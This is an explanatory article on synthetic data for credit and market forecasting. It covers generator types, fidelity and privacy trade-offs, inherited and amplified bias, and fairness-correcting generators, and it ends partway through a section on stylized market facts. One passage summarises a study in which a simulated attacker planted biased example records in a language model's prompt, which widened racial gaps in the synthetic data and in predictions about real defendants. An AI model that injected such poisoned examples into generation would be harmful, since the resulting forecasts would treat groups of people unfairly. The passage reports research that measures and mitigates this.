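# Synthetic Data in High-Stakes Forecasting: Inherited Bias, Fidelity Gaps and Re-identification

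## What is synthetic data, and what do forecasters use it for?

Synthetic data are records or series that a model or a set of rules produces to stand in for real data. Examples include a table of invented loan applicants and a ten-year price history for an invented market. Banks, funds, hospitals and regulators use them to build and test forecasts of defaults, market losses, fraud and illness. Robertson (2026), in *Making it up carefully*, traces the idea to Donald Rubin, a Harvard professor who in 1993 wanted to analyze 1990 US census records without exposing the people in them.

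Definitions of synthetic data differ on whether the data must omit private information. The Royal Society's definition covers any data that a purpose-built model or algorithm generates to solve a data science task. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) *Using Synthetic Data in Financial Services* (2024) quotes that definition in the work of an expert group the FCA convened. The group's second report, the FCA's *Generating and Using Synthetic Data for Models in Financial Services* (2025), describes artificial data that replicate the statistical properties of real data "while omitting private or sensitive information". The Royal Society's broader definition is safer, because whether a synthetic dataset omits private information has to be tested.

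A generator is the model or procedure that produces the data. Many generators learn from real records, called training records, and can reproduce whatever was wrong with those records or reveal details about the people in them. Other generators start from rules that an expert writes down, or from aggregate statistics such as total income by district. A generator that never used individual records has none to leak, although a total over only three households is close to an individual record. The risk with rules is that anything the expert leaves out will also be missing from the synthetic data. Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin (2026), in *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference*, make the same distinction between "data-driven" synthetic data and simulations that a user specifies. They consider the simulations typically oversimplified, and hard to write at all for datasets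 with many columns.

Two invented institutions will serve as examples. A lender wants to forecast defaults using 10,000 past loan applications. Each application is one row, which records the applicant's age, income, existing debt, postcode and loan amount, whether the lender granted the loan and, if so, whether the borrower repaid. A fund wants to forecast how much it could lose on a bad day, using ten years of daily returns on its portfolio, or about 2,500 trading days. The worst 1 percent is only 25 days, so the fund wants more examples of such days.

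### How the generators work

Parametric simulation starts from an equation with a few adjustable numbers. For the fund, a common choice is a GARCH model, which makes each day's return a random draw scaled by that day's volatility σ, and makes the volatility depend on the day before:

σ²ₜ = ω + α·r²ₜ₋₁ + β·σ²ₜ₋₁

Here r is the return, measured from its average. An analyst estimates ω, α and β from the 2,500 real days and then draws as many artificial days as the fund wants. A large move yesterday raises today's volatility, so turbulent days come in clusters, as they do in real markets. *Synthetic Financial Data Generation for Enhanced Financial Modelling* (2025) uses a related model, ARIMA-GARCH, as the baseline for judging neural generators. The block bootstrap, which needs no equation, draws stretches of, say, 20 consecutive days at random from the real history, with replacement, and joins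 them end to end. This preserves the real order of days within each stretch but not across the joins. Because a bootstrap only resamples observed records, as Abdel-Azim and colleagues point out, no artificial day can be worse than the worst real one.

A Bayesian network suits tables like the lender's. It consists of a diagram of which columns depend directly on which others, and a probability table for each column given the columns it depends on. A small one might read:

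P(age, income, debt, default) = P(age) · P(income | age) · P(debt | income) · P(default | income, debt)

The generator makes an applicant by drawing an age, then an income from those typical at that age, and so on down the diagram. This diagram has no arrow from age to default, so artificial applicants with the same income and debt default at the same rate at every age, whatever the real records show. PrivBayes estimates such a network under a formal privacy guarantee. The Gaussian copula, another classical method, keeps each column's distribution and links the columns through the correlations of a multivariate normal distribution. *Measuring Privacy Risks and Tradeoffs in Financial Synthetic Data Generation* (Zuo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares it with three other generators on six datasets, mostly about bank customers and borrowers.

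Generative adversarial networks (GANs) pair two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial records, and the discriminator scores how likely each real or artificial record is to be real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate real from artificial records better and adjusting the generator to make them harder to separate. CTGAN is a version for tables and TimeGAN is one for time series. Training can be unstable and can end in mode collapse, where the output covers only a narrow range of the real data. CTGAN counters this by showing the networks rare categories more often, but it can overrepresent them. In one of Zuo and colleagues' credit datasets, 6.68 percent of borrowers had run into financial distress, compared with 33 percent in CTGAN's version.

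A variational autoencoder (VAE) uses an encoder network to reduce each real record to a short list of numbers and a decoder network to reconstruct the record from that list. Training penalizes both poor reconstructions and lists that stray from a standard bell-curve distribution. After training, the decoder alone can generate new records from random draws from the bell curve. These records tend to be too close to the typical case. On the same credit dataset, a VAE for tables, TVAE, cut the share of distressed borrowers to 1.86 percent. *Deep Generative Models for Synthetic Financial Data* (2025) reports a similar weakness on daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index, where TimeGAN tracked volatility more closely and a VAE smoothed away the extreme moves, which matter most to the fund. According to surveys that *Fiaingen* (2025) cites, GANs and VAEs nonetheless dominate research on synthetic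 market series and financial tables.

To train a diffusion model, developers mix a real record z₀ with increasing proportions of random noise ε, zₜ = √ᾱₜ·z₀ + √(1−ᾱₜ)·ε, where ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, and a neural network learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate a record, the model starts with pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise step by step until a clean record remains. Training is more stable than a GAN's, but generating each record takes many steps, and long or high-frequency market series still require a lot of computation.

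Language models generate a sequence one piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on all the pieces before it. The sequence can be a loan application written as text or a series of trades. In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues at JPMorgan (2026) encoded each buy order, sell order or cancellation, with its timing, price and size, as one of 16,384 tokens. They then trained a 524-million-parameter network, of the kind used in language models, on data from more than 9,000 US stocks to predict the next token.

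Agent-based simulation generates data by modeling the participants in a market. A programmer writes rules for them, such as a trader who buys after prices rise or a dealer who always quotes both a buying and a selling price, and a matching system turns their orders into trades. Prices result from these interactions. The programmer can then change a participant's behavior and observe the effect, which is impossible with recorded prices. But the results depend on how realistic the rules are, and *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) cites doubts that hand-written behavior captures real-world complexity. TradeFM combines simulation with a learned model. It sends the orders it generates to a rule-based market simulator and uses the resulting price to help predict the next order.

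### What forecasters do with synthetic data

The most direct use is to enlarge a training set. Fraud makes up a tiny share of payments, so a bank training a fraud detector may add artificial examples of fraud to the real ones. SMOTE, the standard older technique, creates each new example between two similar real ones. Outside finance, forecasters sometimes have too few records of any kind. In San Antonio, Texas, Wei Zhai's team is modeling how houses trap heat in a neighborhood where it has sensors in at least 20 homes. Zhai told Robertson that synthetic data stand in for readings from homes without sensors.

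Synthetic data can also replace real training data entirely. A time-series foundation model trains once on a large and varied collection of series, then forecasts a new series from its history alone, without fitting any parameters to it. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) calls this zero-shot forecasting. Several such models see no real series in their main training. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) uses series simulated from a classical seasonal equation with heavy-tailed noise. In *TempoPFN*, Moroshan, Siems and colleagues (2025) mixed several sources, including stochastic differential equations and audio synthesis, and their model beat most models trained on real data on public benchmarks. In November 2026, Si Salem, Doroch and colleagues reported in *TAFSUT* that their model ranked first among the fully synthetic models they compared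 on two such benchmarks. After further adaptation on real data, it was competitive with leading open-weight forecasters. All three projects use rules to generate their series. Their results show that a model can learn trend, season and noise from invented series, but they are not evidence that an artificial copy of the lender's applications can replace the real applications.

Forecasters also use synthetic data to test existing models under conditions that are rare or absent in historical data. A fund with one decade of history can run a backtest, a trial of a strategy or forecast on past or simulated data, across thousands of artificial decades. It can also set economic conditions, such as a sharp rise in interest rates, and generate returns to match. JPMorgan Chase generates synthetic data to simulate market behavior for risk management, according to Global Finance's *Banks Send In The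 Clones*, and Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues list stress testing among the purposes of TradeFM. Similarly, computer security engineers test intrusion-detection software on artificial activity logs containing attacks that are missing from the real logs.

Sharing comes closest to Rubin's original purpose. Banks cannot give customers' transactions to every firm that sells software for detecting money laundering. *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering Project Report* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, April 2026) describes a substitute from the FCA and three partners. They took real banking data without personal details, added laundering patterns defined by experts (such as money moving in a circle through intermediaries), and trained a privacy-protecting generator on the mixture. Firms could then test their detection tools on the output under contract. The output has the weaknesses of both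 learned and rule-built data. The generator produced each transaction independently, so it had trouble reproducing behavior that unfolds over time, and the added patterns cover only the laundering that experts already know about. Gosland and colleagues conclude that such data should complement live data, not replace them. In medicine, researchers created anonymized synthetic datasets during the COVID-19 pandemic to study how symptoms matched infections.

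It is hard to establish how common these uses are. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (CCAF), found that 57 percent of firms were piloting or had deployed AI for fraud detection and 54 percent for credit risk and underwriting, but synthetic data is not among its 28 listed uses. Global Finance reports that NatWest, Monzo and Santander "explore" synthetic data for training AI models, which may not mean they use it. The research firm IDC predicts that privacy rules will push 35 percent of organizations in the European Union to rely on synthetic data by 2027.

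### Fidelity, utility and privacy

People evaluate synthetic data on fidelity, utility and privacy. Fidelity is how closely the data reproduce the statistical properties of the real data. Utility is how well they serve a stated task, such as training a model to forecast defaults. Privacy concerns the risk that someone could link a record, or information drawn from the dataset, to a particular real person.

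Suppose the lender's generator copies its 10,000 training records. Fidelity is perfect, so a forecast trained on the copy is as good as one trained on the originals. But the copy provides no privacy, because anyone who receives the file has the customers' data. Now suppose the lender instead shuffles each column separately, so that one applicant's income appears beside another's debt and a third's repayment record. Hardly any row describes a real customer, although one enormous income might still identify somebody. Each column keeps its exact distribution, but the file is useless for forecasting because the links between income, debt and repayment are gone. Useful generators fall between these two extremes, and making their output more useful means restoring detail, including detail about unusual borrowers, who are the easiest to recognize.

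The shuffled file also shows that fidelity, on a narrow measure, does not guarantee utility. To measure utility directly, analysts train a model on synthetic data and test it on real data (TSTR). The lender would first set aside, say, 2,000 real applications as a holdout set, used only for comparison. It would train the generator on the other 8,000 and produce synthetic applications. Then it would fit one default model to the synthetic applications and another to the 8,000 real ones, and score both on the holdout set. The gap between the scores shows how much performance the lender loses by using synthetic data. The holdout set has to be kept from the generator as well as the default models, because a generator trained on those 2,000 records can pass information about them into the synthetic data and make it look more useful than it is.

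Zuo and colleagues ran this comparison on the records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, forecasting whether each client would default the following month. They scored forecasts by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of defaulters and the share of non-defaulters that the model classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure. The two fidelity scores run from 0 to 1. TabDiff is a diffusion model for tabular data.

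| Training data | Match of single columns | Match of pairs of columns | Balanced accuracy on real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | – | – | 0.658 |
| TabDiff | 0.980 | 0.972 | 0.642 |
| TVAE | 0.903 | 0.844 | 0.635 |
| CTGAN | 0.847 | 0.801 | 0.609 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.873 | 0.823 | 0.546 |

The copula beats CTGAN on both measures of fidelity, but a forecasting model trained on the copula's data does little better than guessing. Zuo and colleagues suggest that the copula may miss relationships among categories that the model could have used. A lender that checked only whether the columns and their correlations looked right would have preferred the dataset that was worse for forecasting.

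Privacy protection also measurably reduces accuracy. The same researchers built a version of CTGAN with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change an algorithm's output. They enforced this limit by adding noise during training. On the Taiwanese data, balanced accuracy was 0.673 with no noise, about 0.61 at the weak and middle privacy settings, and 0.554 at the strongest.

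A holdout set that the lender picks at random comes from the same years as the training records, with the same interest rates and lending policy, but forecasts have to work in later periods. An out-of-time test therefore scores the model on real data from after all the data used to build the generator and the forecasting model. Kawawa-Beaudan and colleagues trained on trading data from February to December 2024 and tested on data from January to September 2025. The lender could hold back its latest year of applications. The fund has a harder choice, because each year it reserves for testing is a tenth of its history, and testing on a calm year would show little about how its forecast performs in a crash.

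## How do biases in historical records reach a forecast through synthetic data?

A generator that learns from records estimates their joint distribution, which is how often each combination of values occurs. That estimate does not separate facts about borrowers from the habits of the loan officers who judged them. Suppose the lender approved 4,800 of its 8,000 applicants in group A (60 percent) and 800 of its 2,000 applicants in group B (40 percent). A generator that works perfectly will produce artificial applicants with the same two approval rates.

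Demographic parity holds when every group receives the favorable outcome at the same rate. Analysts measure the gap between groups as a difference, here 20 percentage points, or as a ratio, here 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, where 1 means parity. Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Internal Data*, call this ratio disparate impact. Generating more synthetic data does not change the underlying ratio. A file of 500 artificial applicants might give 0.60 or 0.75 by chance, but a file of ten million will give a value very close to 0.67. The synthetic data reproduce a distortion in the historical records, which is called inherited bias.

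### From the lender's records to its forecast

Writing x for an applicant's income, debt, postcode and other details, the joint distribution splits into four parts:

P(group, x, decision, repayment) = P(group) · P(x | group) · P(decision | x, group) · P(repayment | x, group, decision)

Bias can enter through any of them. P(group) reflects who applied. *Fairness in AI* (2024) gives the example of a hiring system that keeps rejecting women until some stop applying. If the lender's refusals of group B applicants became well known, some creditworthy people in that group will not have applied. They are missing from the records, so the generator has no data from which to produce people like them.

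P(x | group) describes the recorded data about the people in each group. *FairTabGen* (2025) attributes bias in health data to some groups' limited access to care and to biased clinical proxies, which are recorded quantities that stand in for the one a doctor cares about. For example, the amount a hospital has spent on a patient understates the illness of someone who could not get treatment. A generator trained on these records reproduces that understatement in the synthetic data.

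P(decision | x, group) reflects the loan officers' past decisions. A model trained to predict approval learns the officers' standards, including a higher bar for group B if they applied one. Deleting the group column can leave part of this bias in place, because other columns can act as proxies for group. Suppose 80 percent of group B live in one district, along with 10 percent of group A. The district then has 1,600 applicants from B and 800 from A. If each group's approval rate is the same everywhere, the lender approved 46.7 percent of applicants in that district and 58.9 percent elsewhere. A model that uses only the applicant's district gives group B an average approval probability of 49.1 percent and group A 57.7 percent, so 8.6 points of the original 20-point gap remain.

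The last part, P(repayment | x, group, decision), is incomplete because the lender knows how loans turned out only for the 5,600 applicants it approved. It has no outcome for 40 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B. A faithful generator leaves the same cells blank. A developer can make it fill them in, but only by extrapolating from approved applicants with similar details. If officers approved people after interviews that were not recorded in the file, approved and refused applicants differ in ways that no column captures, and the filled-in outcomes will be wrong by an unknown amount. The error can go in either direction, because the refused applicants may have been riskier than their records suggest, or the officers may have turned away good borrowers.

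### Failed firms and single periods

Market records can also leave out firms or funds that no longer exist, which causes survivorship bias. The fund's data has this bias if its ten years of returns describe the stocks it holds today rather than those it held at the time. If 100 of 1,000 companies went bankrupt over the decade and wiped out their shareholders, while the other 900 doubled in value, an investor who had bought equal amounts of all 1,000 would have gained 80 percent. The 900 survivors show a gain of 100 percent and no bankruptcies, and a generator trained on their prices will show roughly the same. A GARCH model can generate a worse day than any in the record, but its parameters would still come only from companies that survived.

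Samples dominated by one period cause a similar problem. Suppose 2,000 of the fund's 2,500 days came from a calm market, where the standard deviation of daily returns (how much they typically varied) was 0.8 percent, and 500 came from a turbulent one, where it was 2 percent. Over the whole record, the standard deviation is 1.15 percent. If half the days in the next decade are turbulent, it will be 1.52 percent, so even a generator that reproduces the record perfectly will understate the fund's volatility by a quarter. Generating thousands of artificial decades does not help, because each has the same four-to-one mix of calm and turbulent days. TradeFM's training data likewise contain a very large number of orders but cover only eleven months.

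The fund can correct some of this bias in the source data by adding the price histories of delisted companies and prices from earlier years. It can also set the generator to produce more turbulent days, but their share is then the analyst's assumption rather than an estimate from data.

### When the generator makes the gap larger

Now suppose the generator no longer copies the records accurately and produces half as many approved applicants from group B as it should, but the right number of all other applicants. The synthetic file has 400 approved and 1,200 refused applicants from B, so B's approval rate is 400/1,600, or 25 percent, and the ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.42. This is bias amplification, because the distortion is larger than in the records.

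The lender needs a different check for each problem. Comparing the synthetic records with the real ones reveals amplification, because the approval rates differ. It cannot reveal inherited bias, because a synthetic file that reproduces the 0.67 exactly gets a perfect fidelity score. To find inherited bias, the lender has to check the real records for bias.

Generators can easily lose approved applicants from group B, who make up only 8 percent of the file. A narrower profile within that group, such as self-employed applicants over 60, may cover just five rows. Most generators are trained to do well on average across all records, so errors on so few rows have little effect on training. In a GAN, the discriminator does not directly penalize the generator for profiles it never produces. VAEs drift toward the typical case, which is how TVAE lost most of the distressed borrowers in the credit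 data. The noise added for differential privacy also tends to blur small groups more than large ones.

It is hard to predict which group a generator will underrepresent. *MedEqualizer* (2025) trained three GANs on the same hospital records and compared each demographic group's share of the real and synthetic data. CTGAN produced far too few White patients who survived, especially older women. HealthGAN produced almost the right share of these patients, and MedGAN produced enough of them or too many. A hospital therefore has to check the output of the generator it uses and cannot assume that only minorities will be underrepresented.

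An experiment by Sarmin, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Fair Synthetic Tabular Data*, shows bias being both inherited and amplified. They trained several GANs on four datasets and measured the gap in favorable outcomes between two groups. In data on criminal defendants, a standard GAN inherited the gap between ethnic groups, which was 0.26 in both the real and the synthetic data. ADS-GAN, a generator designed to protect privacy, amplified the gap between age groups in a bank's marketing records from 0.026 to 0.12, but narrowed the gap among the defendants to 0.20. These figures are safest to compare with one another, because the gap in the same real data can differ between papers. For Adult, a dataset of incomes from the 1994 US census, Sarmin and colleagues report a gap of 0.07 between men and women, whereas the group shares listed by Panagiotou, Ronval and colleagues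 (2025), in *TABFAIRGDT*, imply about 0.20.

Ramineni and colleagues measured how far the joint distribution of race and income in synthetic versions of the Adult data was from the original. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 0.132 for CTGAN's output and 0.005 for a baseline that generated every column independently, and so had no link between race and income. The two tied at 0.935 on the average match of single columns. CTGAN ran on its default settings, and tuning might have improved it, but checking only the single columns would not have shown a developer that it needed tuning.

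### Bias from a language model's prompt

A language model can generate table rows without any training on the lender's file if the developer pastes example records into the prompt and asks for more like them. *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* (Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely the output follows such examples, using four open models with roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters and generating 5,000 rows for each setting.

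When they raised the share of Black people among the examples, the share in the output rose linearly, and it followed the examples more closely with 80 examples than with 20. They then varied the share of women in the examples who had high incomes, while instructing the model to produce equal numbers of women and men. The share of high earners among the synthetic women followed the examples, while the share among the synthetic men stayed near one half. In a third test, they made high incomes more common among Black women and White men and less common among White women and Black men. One of the models, Granite-8B, reproduced this pattern too. Comparing only men with women, or only Black people with White people, can miss it because the changes largely cancel out within each group.

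The researchers used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants for predicting who will reoffend, to test whether such bias reaches a forecast. They replaced 24 or 48 of the 80 examples with invented African-American defendants who had reoffended but whose other details were unremarkable. Then they trained a random forest classifier on the synthetic rows and scored it on real defendants. In the table, each gap is the difference in favorable outcomes between African-American defendants and everyone else. Macro F1 is an accuracy score that gives both outcomes equal weight, and its maximum is 1.

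| Generator | Altered examples | Gap in synthetic data | Gap in predictions for real people | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real training data) | – | – | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 of 80 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 of 80 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 48 of 80 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Qwen-70B | 0 of 80 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-70B | 24 of 80 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
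| Qwen-70B | 48 of 80 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

With Mistral-7B, the gap in predictions grew sevenfold while accuracy ended slightly higher than it began, so a team that tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem. When Recasens and colleagues withheld race from the classifier, the gap grew much less but still increased slightly, as the postcode example suggests it would. The bias did not always reach the predictions. On the Adult data with Mixtral-8x7B, the gap rose from 0.16 to 0.20 and then fell to 0.14 as the number of altered examples increased.

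A simulated attacker produced these examples, and a bank's own records would not be so neatly arranged. But two of the results matter even without an attacker. First, Qwen-70B produced a gap of 0.51 from unaltered examples, so some of the bias probably came from associations the model had acquired in its original training. Second, 80 records is a small sample, so a developer who picks them at random from unaltered data can introduce a large bias by chance. When the researchers drew clean sets of 80 from the real COMPAS data, the middle 95 percent ranged from a gap of 0.35 against African-American defendants to one of 0.11 in their favor.

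Repairing the prompt helped only partly. The most consistent remedy was to drop examples one at a time until the two groups had nearly equal outcomes. With 24 altered examples, this cut the gap in predictions on COMPAS from 0.32 to 0.12 for Granite-8B, but only from 0.43 to 0.36 for Qwen-70B. Instructing Qwen-70B to balance the outcomes reduced the gap to 0.05, but macro F1 was then 0.39, compared with 0.55 to 0.59 with the other remedies.

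### Feedback loops

Amplification compounds when one generator's output becomes the next one's training data. If the lender's generator loses half of group B's approved applicants in every round, B's approval rate falls from 40 percent to 25, then 14, then 8. *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) describes how a model's mistakes and biases become part of the "ground truth" for later models. The lender's own decisions can also feed bias back into the data, because any refusals based on its forecast enter next year's records.

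Bias need not grow in such a loop. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto found that the degree of amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. The lender's model might, for example, use only the applicant's group. If it labels new applicants by random draw, approving 60 percent of A and 40 percent of B, the ratio of approval rates stays at 0.67 in the next training set. If it instead assigns each applicant the more likely outcome for their group, it approves everyone in A and no one in B, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100 in one round.

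In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 27,752 human-written biographies divided equally among 28 professions. The model then rewrote the biographies, keeping the first 30 tokens of each and composing the rest, and was trained on the result. They repeated this feedback loop for five rounds. After each round, they measured the differences in how well the model recognized men's and women's professions and combined them into one score.

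That score rose from 13.2 to 19.4, with a peak of 20.4 in the fourth round. Female nurses and male professors became easier to recognize, so the loop exaggerated associations that were already in the biographies. Perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. That improvement is less impressive than it sounds, because Proskurina and colleagues computed perplexity on each round's own training text, and machine-written text tends to be easier to predict. They conclude that bias can grow before the usual warning signs appear. This was true after one round, when the bias score had reached 15.8 and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had barely moved from 42.1 percent. By the fifth round, MMLU accuracy had dropped to 32.1 percent, a clear warning sign.

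Other versions of the experiment gave weaker results. When each round restarted from the original model, the score varied between 14.2 and 18.3. When the model wrote whole biographies from three examples, the score rose to 18.8 in the second round and fell back to 13.5 by the fifth, while the model got worse at recognizing professions in general. The experiment supports the claim that loops can widen a gap early on, but not that the gap keeps growing. It used only one small model and one collection of English biographies, so a loop using loan tables could behave differently.

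### Can synthetic data remove bias?

Developers control what a generator produces, so they can try to make its output fairer than the historical records. *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (2021) argues for building fairness constraints into the training data to deal with bias "already at its source". With this approach, a bank could correct one dataset for every team to use instead of adjusting each model separately.

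Rebalancing is the simplest method. The generator produces only records that meet a condition, such as "group B" or "group B and approved". Abdel-Azim and colleagues name SMOTE as the classic tool for this. If the lender uses only the condition "group B" and adds 6,000 artificial applicants, both groups number 8,000, but B's approval rate is still 40 percent and the ratio still 0.67. To reach 60 percent, the lender would have to add 1,000 approved applicants from B, all resembling the 800 whom the officers approved. The 1,200 refusals stay in the file, and a model can still learn to refuse people like them.

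Fairness-constrained generators directly change the link between group and outcome. TABFAIRGDT, the method of Panagiotou and colleagues, builds records one column at a time with decision trees. Each tree uses yes-or-no questions to sort similar records into the same leaf, and the generator draws the next value from those in that leaf. It generates the ordinary columns first, then the sensitive attribute, then the outcome, and it intervenes only in the outcome's tree. There it picks the leaves where changing the outcome would most reduce the gap between groups for the least loss of accuracy, and it stops when the estimated gap reaches zero. In each chosen leaf, it replaces the approval probability p with p(1 − λ) + (1 − p)λ, where the user sets λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.3, an approval rate of 80 percent becomes 62 percent.

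The researchers tested this on six public datasets by training a classifier on the synthetic data and measuring the gap in its predictions for real people who were not in the training data. The table gives these gaps for TABFAIRGDT and three other methods at their strongest fairness settings. FSMOTE is a version of SMOTE that balances groups as well as outcomes. The last row averages AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

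| Dataset | Real data | TABFAIRGDT | TabularARGN | TabFairGAN | FSMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.178 | 0.078 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.225 |
| Dutch census | 0.188 | 0.062 | 0.144 | 0.163 | 0.153 |
| Bank marketing | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 0.051 |
| KDD census | 0.046 | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.181 | 0.060 |
| Utah incomes | 0.196 | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.086 | 0.150 |
| Alabama incomes | 0.111 | 0.066 | 0.038 | 0.025 | 0.076 |
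| Mean AUC | 0.908 | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.820 | 0.901 |

On average, TABFAIRGDT cut the gap by 48 percent and AUC by 1.85 percent. That is a good trade-off, but about half the gap remained even though the method aims for zero. The other methods were less reliable. TabFairGAN nearly quadrupled the gap on the KDD census data, and FSMOTE widened it on three of the six datasets. Several of the other methods also produced impossible records in the Adult data, such as men whose relationship was listed as "wife". TABFAIRGDT avoided this because it doesn't change the ordinary columns. None of the six datasets contains loan decisions. Five cover income or occupation, and the sixth, from the bank, records who opened a deposit.

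The generator in *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026) first learns to compress and reconstruct records, without any adjustment for fairness. A diffusion model then learns to refine the reconstructions, given each person's group. To produce new data, the generator chooses each record's group by a fair coin toss, whatever the proportions in the real data. The researchers write that the result satisfies demographic parity "by construction".

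A coin toss gives equal numbers from A and B, but it does not make their approval rates equal. If the model has learned that the lender approved 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other, the ratio is still 0.67. Parity would also require the two groups' records to look alike, which a coin toss does not achieve. Even so, on Adult, COMPAS and the bank marketing data, the average ratio between groups in a classifier's predictions rose from 0.462 with real training data to 0.702 with synthetic data. AUC averaged 0.708, compared with 0.860 for TabSyn, a leading generator without fairness controls. On COMPAS, where the ratio was highest at 0.885, AUC was only 0.609. This is probably because the synthetic data lost much of the information that separates one person from another, and a model that can barely tell people apart will often give both groups similar predictions.

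The ratio also varied widely by chance, with a mean of 0.687 and a standard deviation of 0.236 across three training runs on the bank data. Nagesh and colleagues chose the better of two classifiers separately for each measure, so the fairness and accuracy figures may come from different classifiers. FairCB, a much simpler method that resamples existing records, averaged a ratio of 0.560 with an AUC of 0.864 in the same comparison.

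### Fair data, unfair decisions

A balanced dataset does not guarantee a balanced model. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) suggests that publishers of fair data can guarantee fair models downstream only if they know how the models will be used, which they often do not.

An example with two income bands shows the problem. Suppose 75 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B have high incomes, and the lender approved 70 percent of high earners and 30 percent of low earners in both groups. The overall approval rates are then 60 percent for group A and 40 percent for group B. A generator corrects the data by changing 400 refusals of low earners in group B to approvals. Both groups now have an approval rate of 60 percent, and the data pass any test of demographic parity.

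The lender trains a model on the corrected data without the group column, which policy forbids it to use, and approves anyone whose predicted chance of approval is above one half. In the corrected data, 70 percent of high earners are approved, as are 41 percent of low earners, up from 30 percent. The model therefore approves all high earners and refuses all low earners, as it would have without the correction. Among real applicants, it approves 75 percent of group A and 25 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.33, which is worse than the loan officers' ratio. If the lender had kept the group column, the model would have approved everyone in group B and 75 percent of group A.

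TABFAIRGDT partly avoids this problem because it changes the outcomes of everyone in a leaf, not just one group's, and a model without the group column can learn such a change. Its gains, like those of FairDiffuseVQVAE, come from tests on real people's records, so they aren't an artifact of the corrected data. But those records come from the same datasets as the training records. If the lender's next applicants have different incomes or come from different districts, the lender has to measure the gap again.

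Reducing one fairness gap can also widen another. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who merit the favorable outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. In one of Recasens and colleagues' tests, on synthetic Adult data generated by Qwen-70B, removing examples until the groups had nearly equal outcomes cut the demographic parity gap in predictions from 0.12 to 0.01 but raised the equal opportunity gap from 0.09 to 0.36. Reporting only the demographic parity gap would hide that increase. Nagesh and colleagues themselves warn that a model trained on corrected data "may appear fair while operating in a biased world".

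For a lender, equal opportunity is also the harder measure to check, because nobody knows which refused applicants would have repaid. This also makes it hard to interpret any loss of accuracy from using fair data. If officers turned away good borrowers from group B, a model that disagrees with their decisions will look less accurate against the historical records but predict repayment better. There is some precedent for this in a 2002 study by Gates and colleagues, cited in *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data*, in which automated mortgage underwriting helped raise approvals of minority and low-income applicants by 30 percent while predicting defaults better. But if the officers were right about the risk, equal approval rates would mean more loans that borrowers in group B cannot repay. No generator can show which of these is true, but the lender could find out by approving a small random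 sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and recording who repays.

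## Why can realistic-looking market data still mislead?

Even a generator trained on a complete market history can produce data that behaves differently from the market, and the difference may not be visible on a chart. The fund could compare ten synthetic years with its ten real ones, find similar quiet stretches and sudden drops in both, and still misjudge how much it could lose on a bad day.

### The stylized facts

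Researchers test whether artificial prices are realistic mainly by checking for stylized facts, which are statistical regularities that appear in most markets and periods. In *Synthetic Data for Portfolios*, Cetingoz and Lehalle (2025) measured these regularities in the daily returns of 433 large US companies from 2010 to 2021.

| Stylized fact | How to measure it | Typical value in the 433 stocks |
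|---|---|---|
| Heavy tails: extreme returns are far more common than under a normal distribution | Tail exponent α, where the chance of a loss larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^α | 2.84 |
| Volatility clustering: large moves tend to follow large moves | Correlation between the sizes (squared or absolute values) of returns some days apart | About 0.23 at one day, halving every ten days |
| No linear autocorrelation: today's return says little about tomorrow's direction | Correlation between returns some days apart | Near 0 |
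| Leverage effect: volatility rises after losses | Correlation between today's return and the size of later returns | About −0.08 at one day, −0.02 at ten |
| Changing correlations: stocks move together more in some periods than in others | Average correlation between pairs of stocks over a moving one-year window | 0.39 for the median pair over the whole period, with sudden rises and falls in the average |

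Analysts usually estimate the tail exponent with Hill's estimator, which takes the k largest losses, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest of the k, and divides 1 by that average. *Towards Realistic and Interpretable Market Simulations* (Hashimoto, 2025) describes 5 percent of the sample as a common choice for k. Exponents close to 3 appear in so many markets that economists call the pattern the cubic law.

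Many papers report kurtosis instead, which is the average fourth power of returns measured in standard deviations. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and "excess" kurtosis is the amount above 3. Kurtosis is unreliable for market data because a few extreme days can dominate it. One ten-standard-deviation day among the fund's 2,500 adds 10⁴/2,500 = 4 to the kurtosis. When the tail exponent is below 4, the true kurtosis is infinite, and any sample's figure depends mostly on its few worst days. The median excess kurtosis of the 433 stocks was 11.8 in 2010–2021 but 3.4 from January 2022 to May 2024, so a generator could match one period and look badly wrong in the other.

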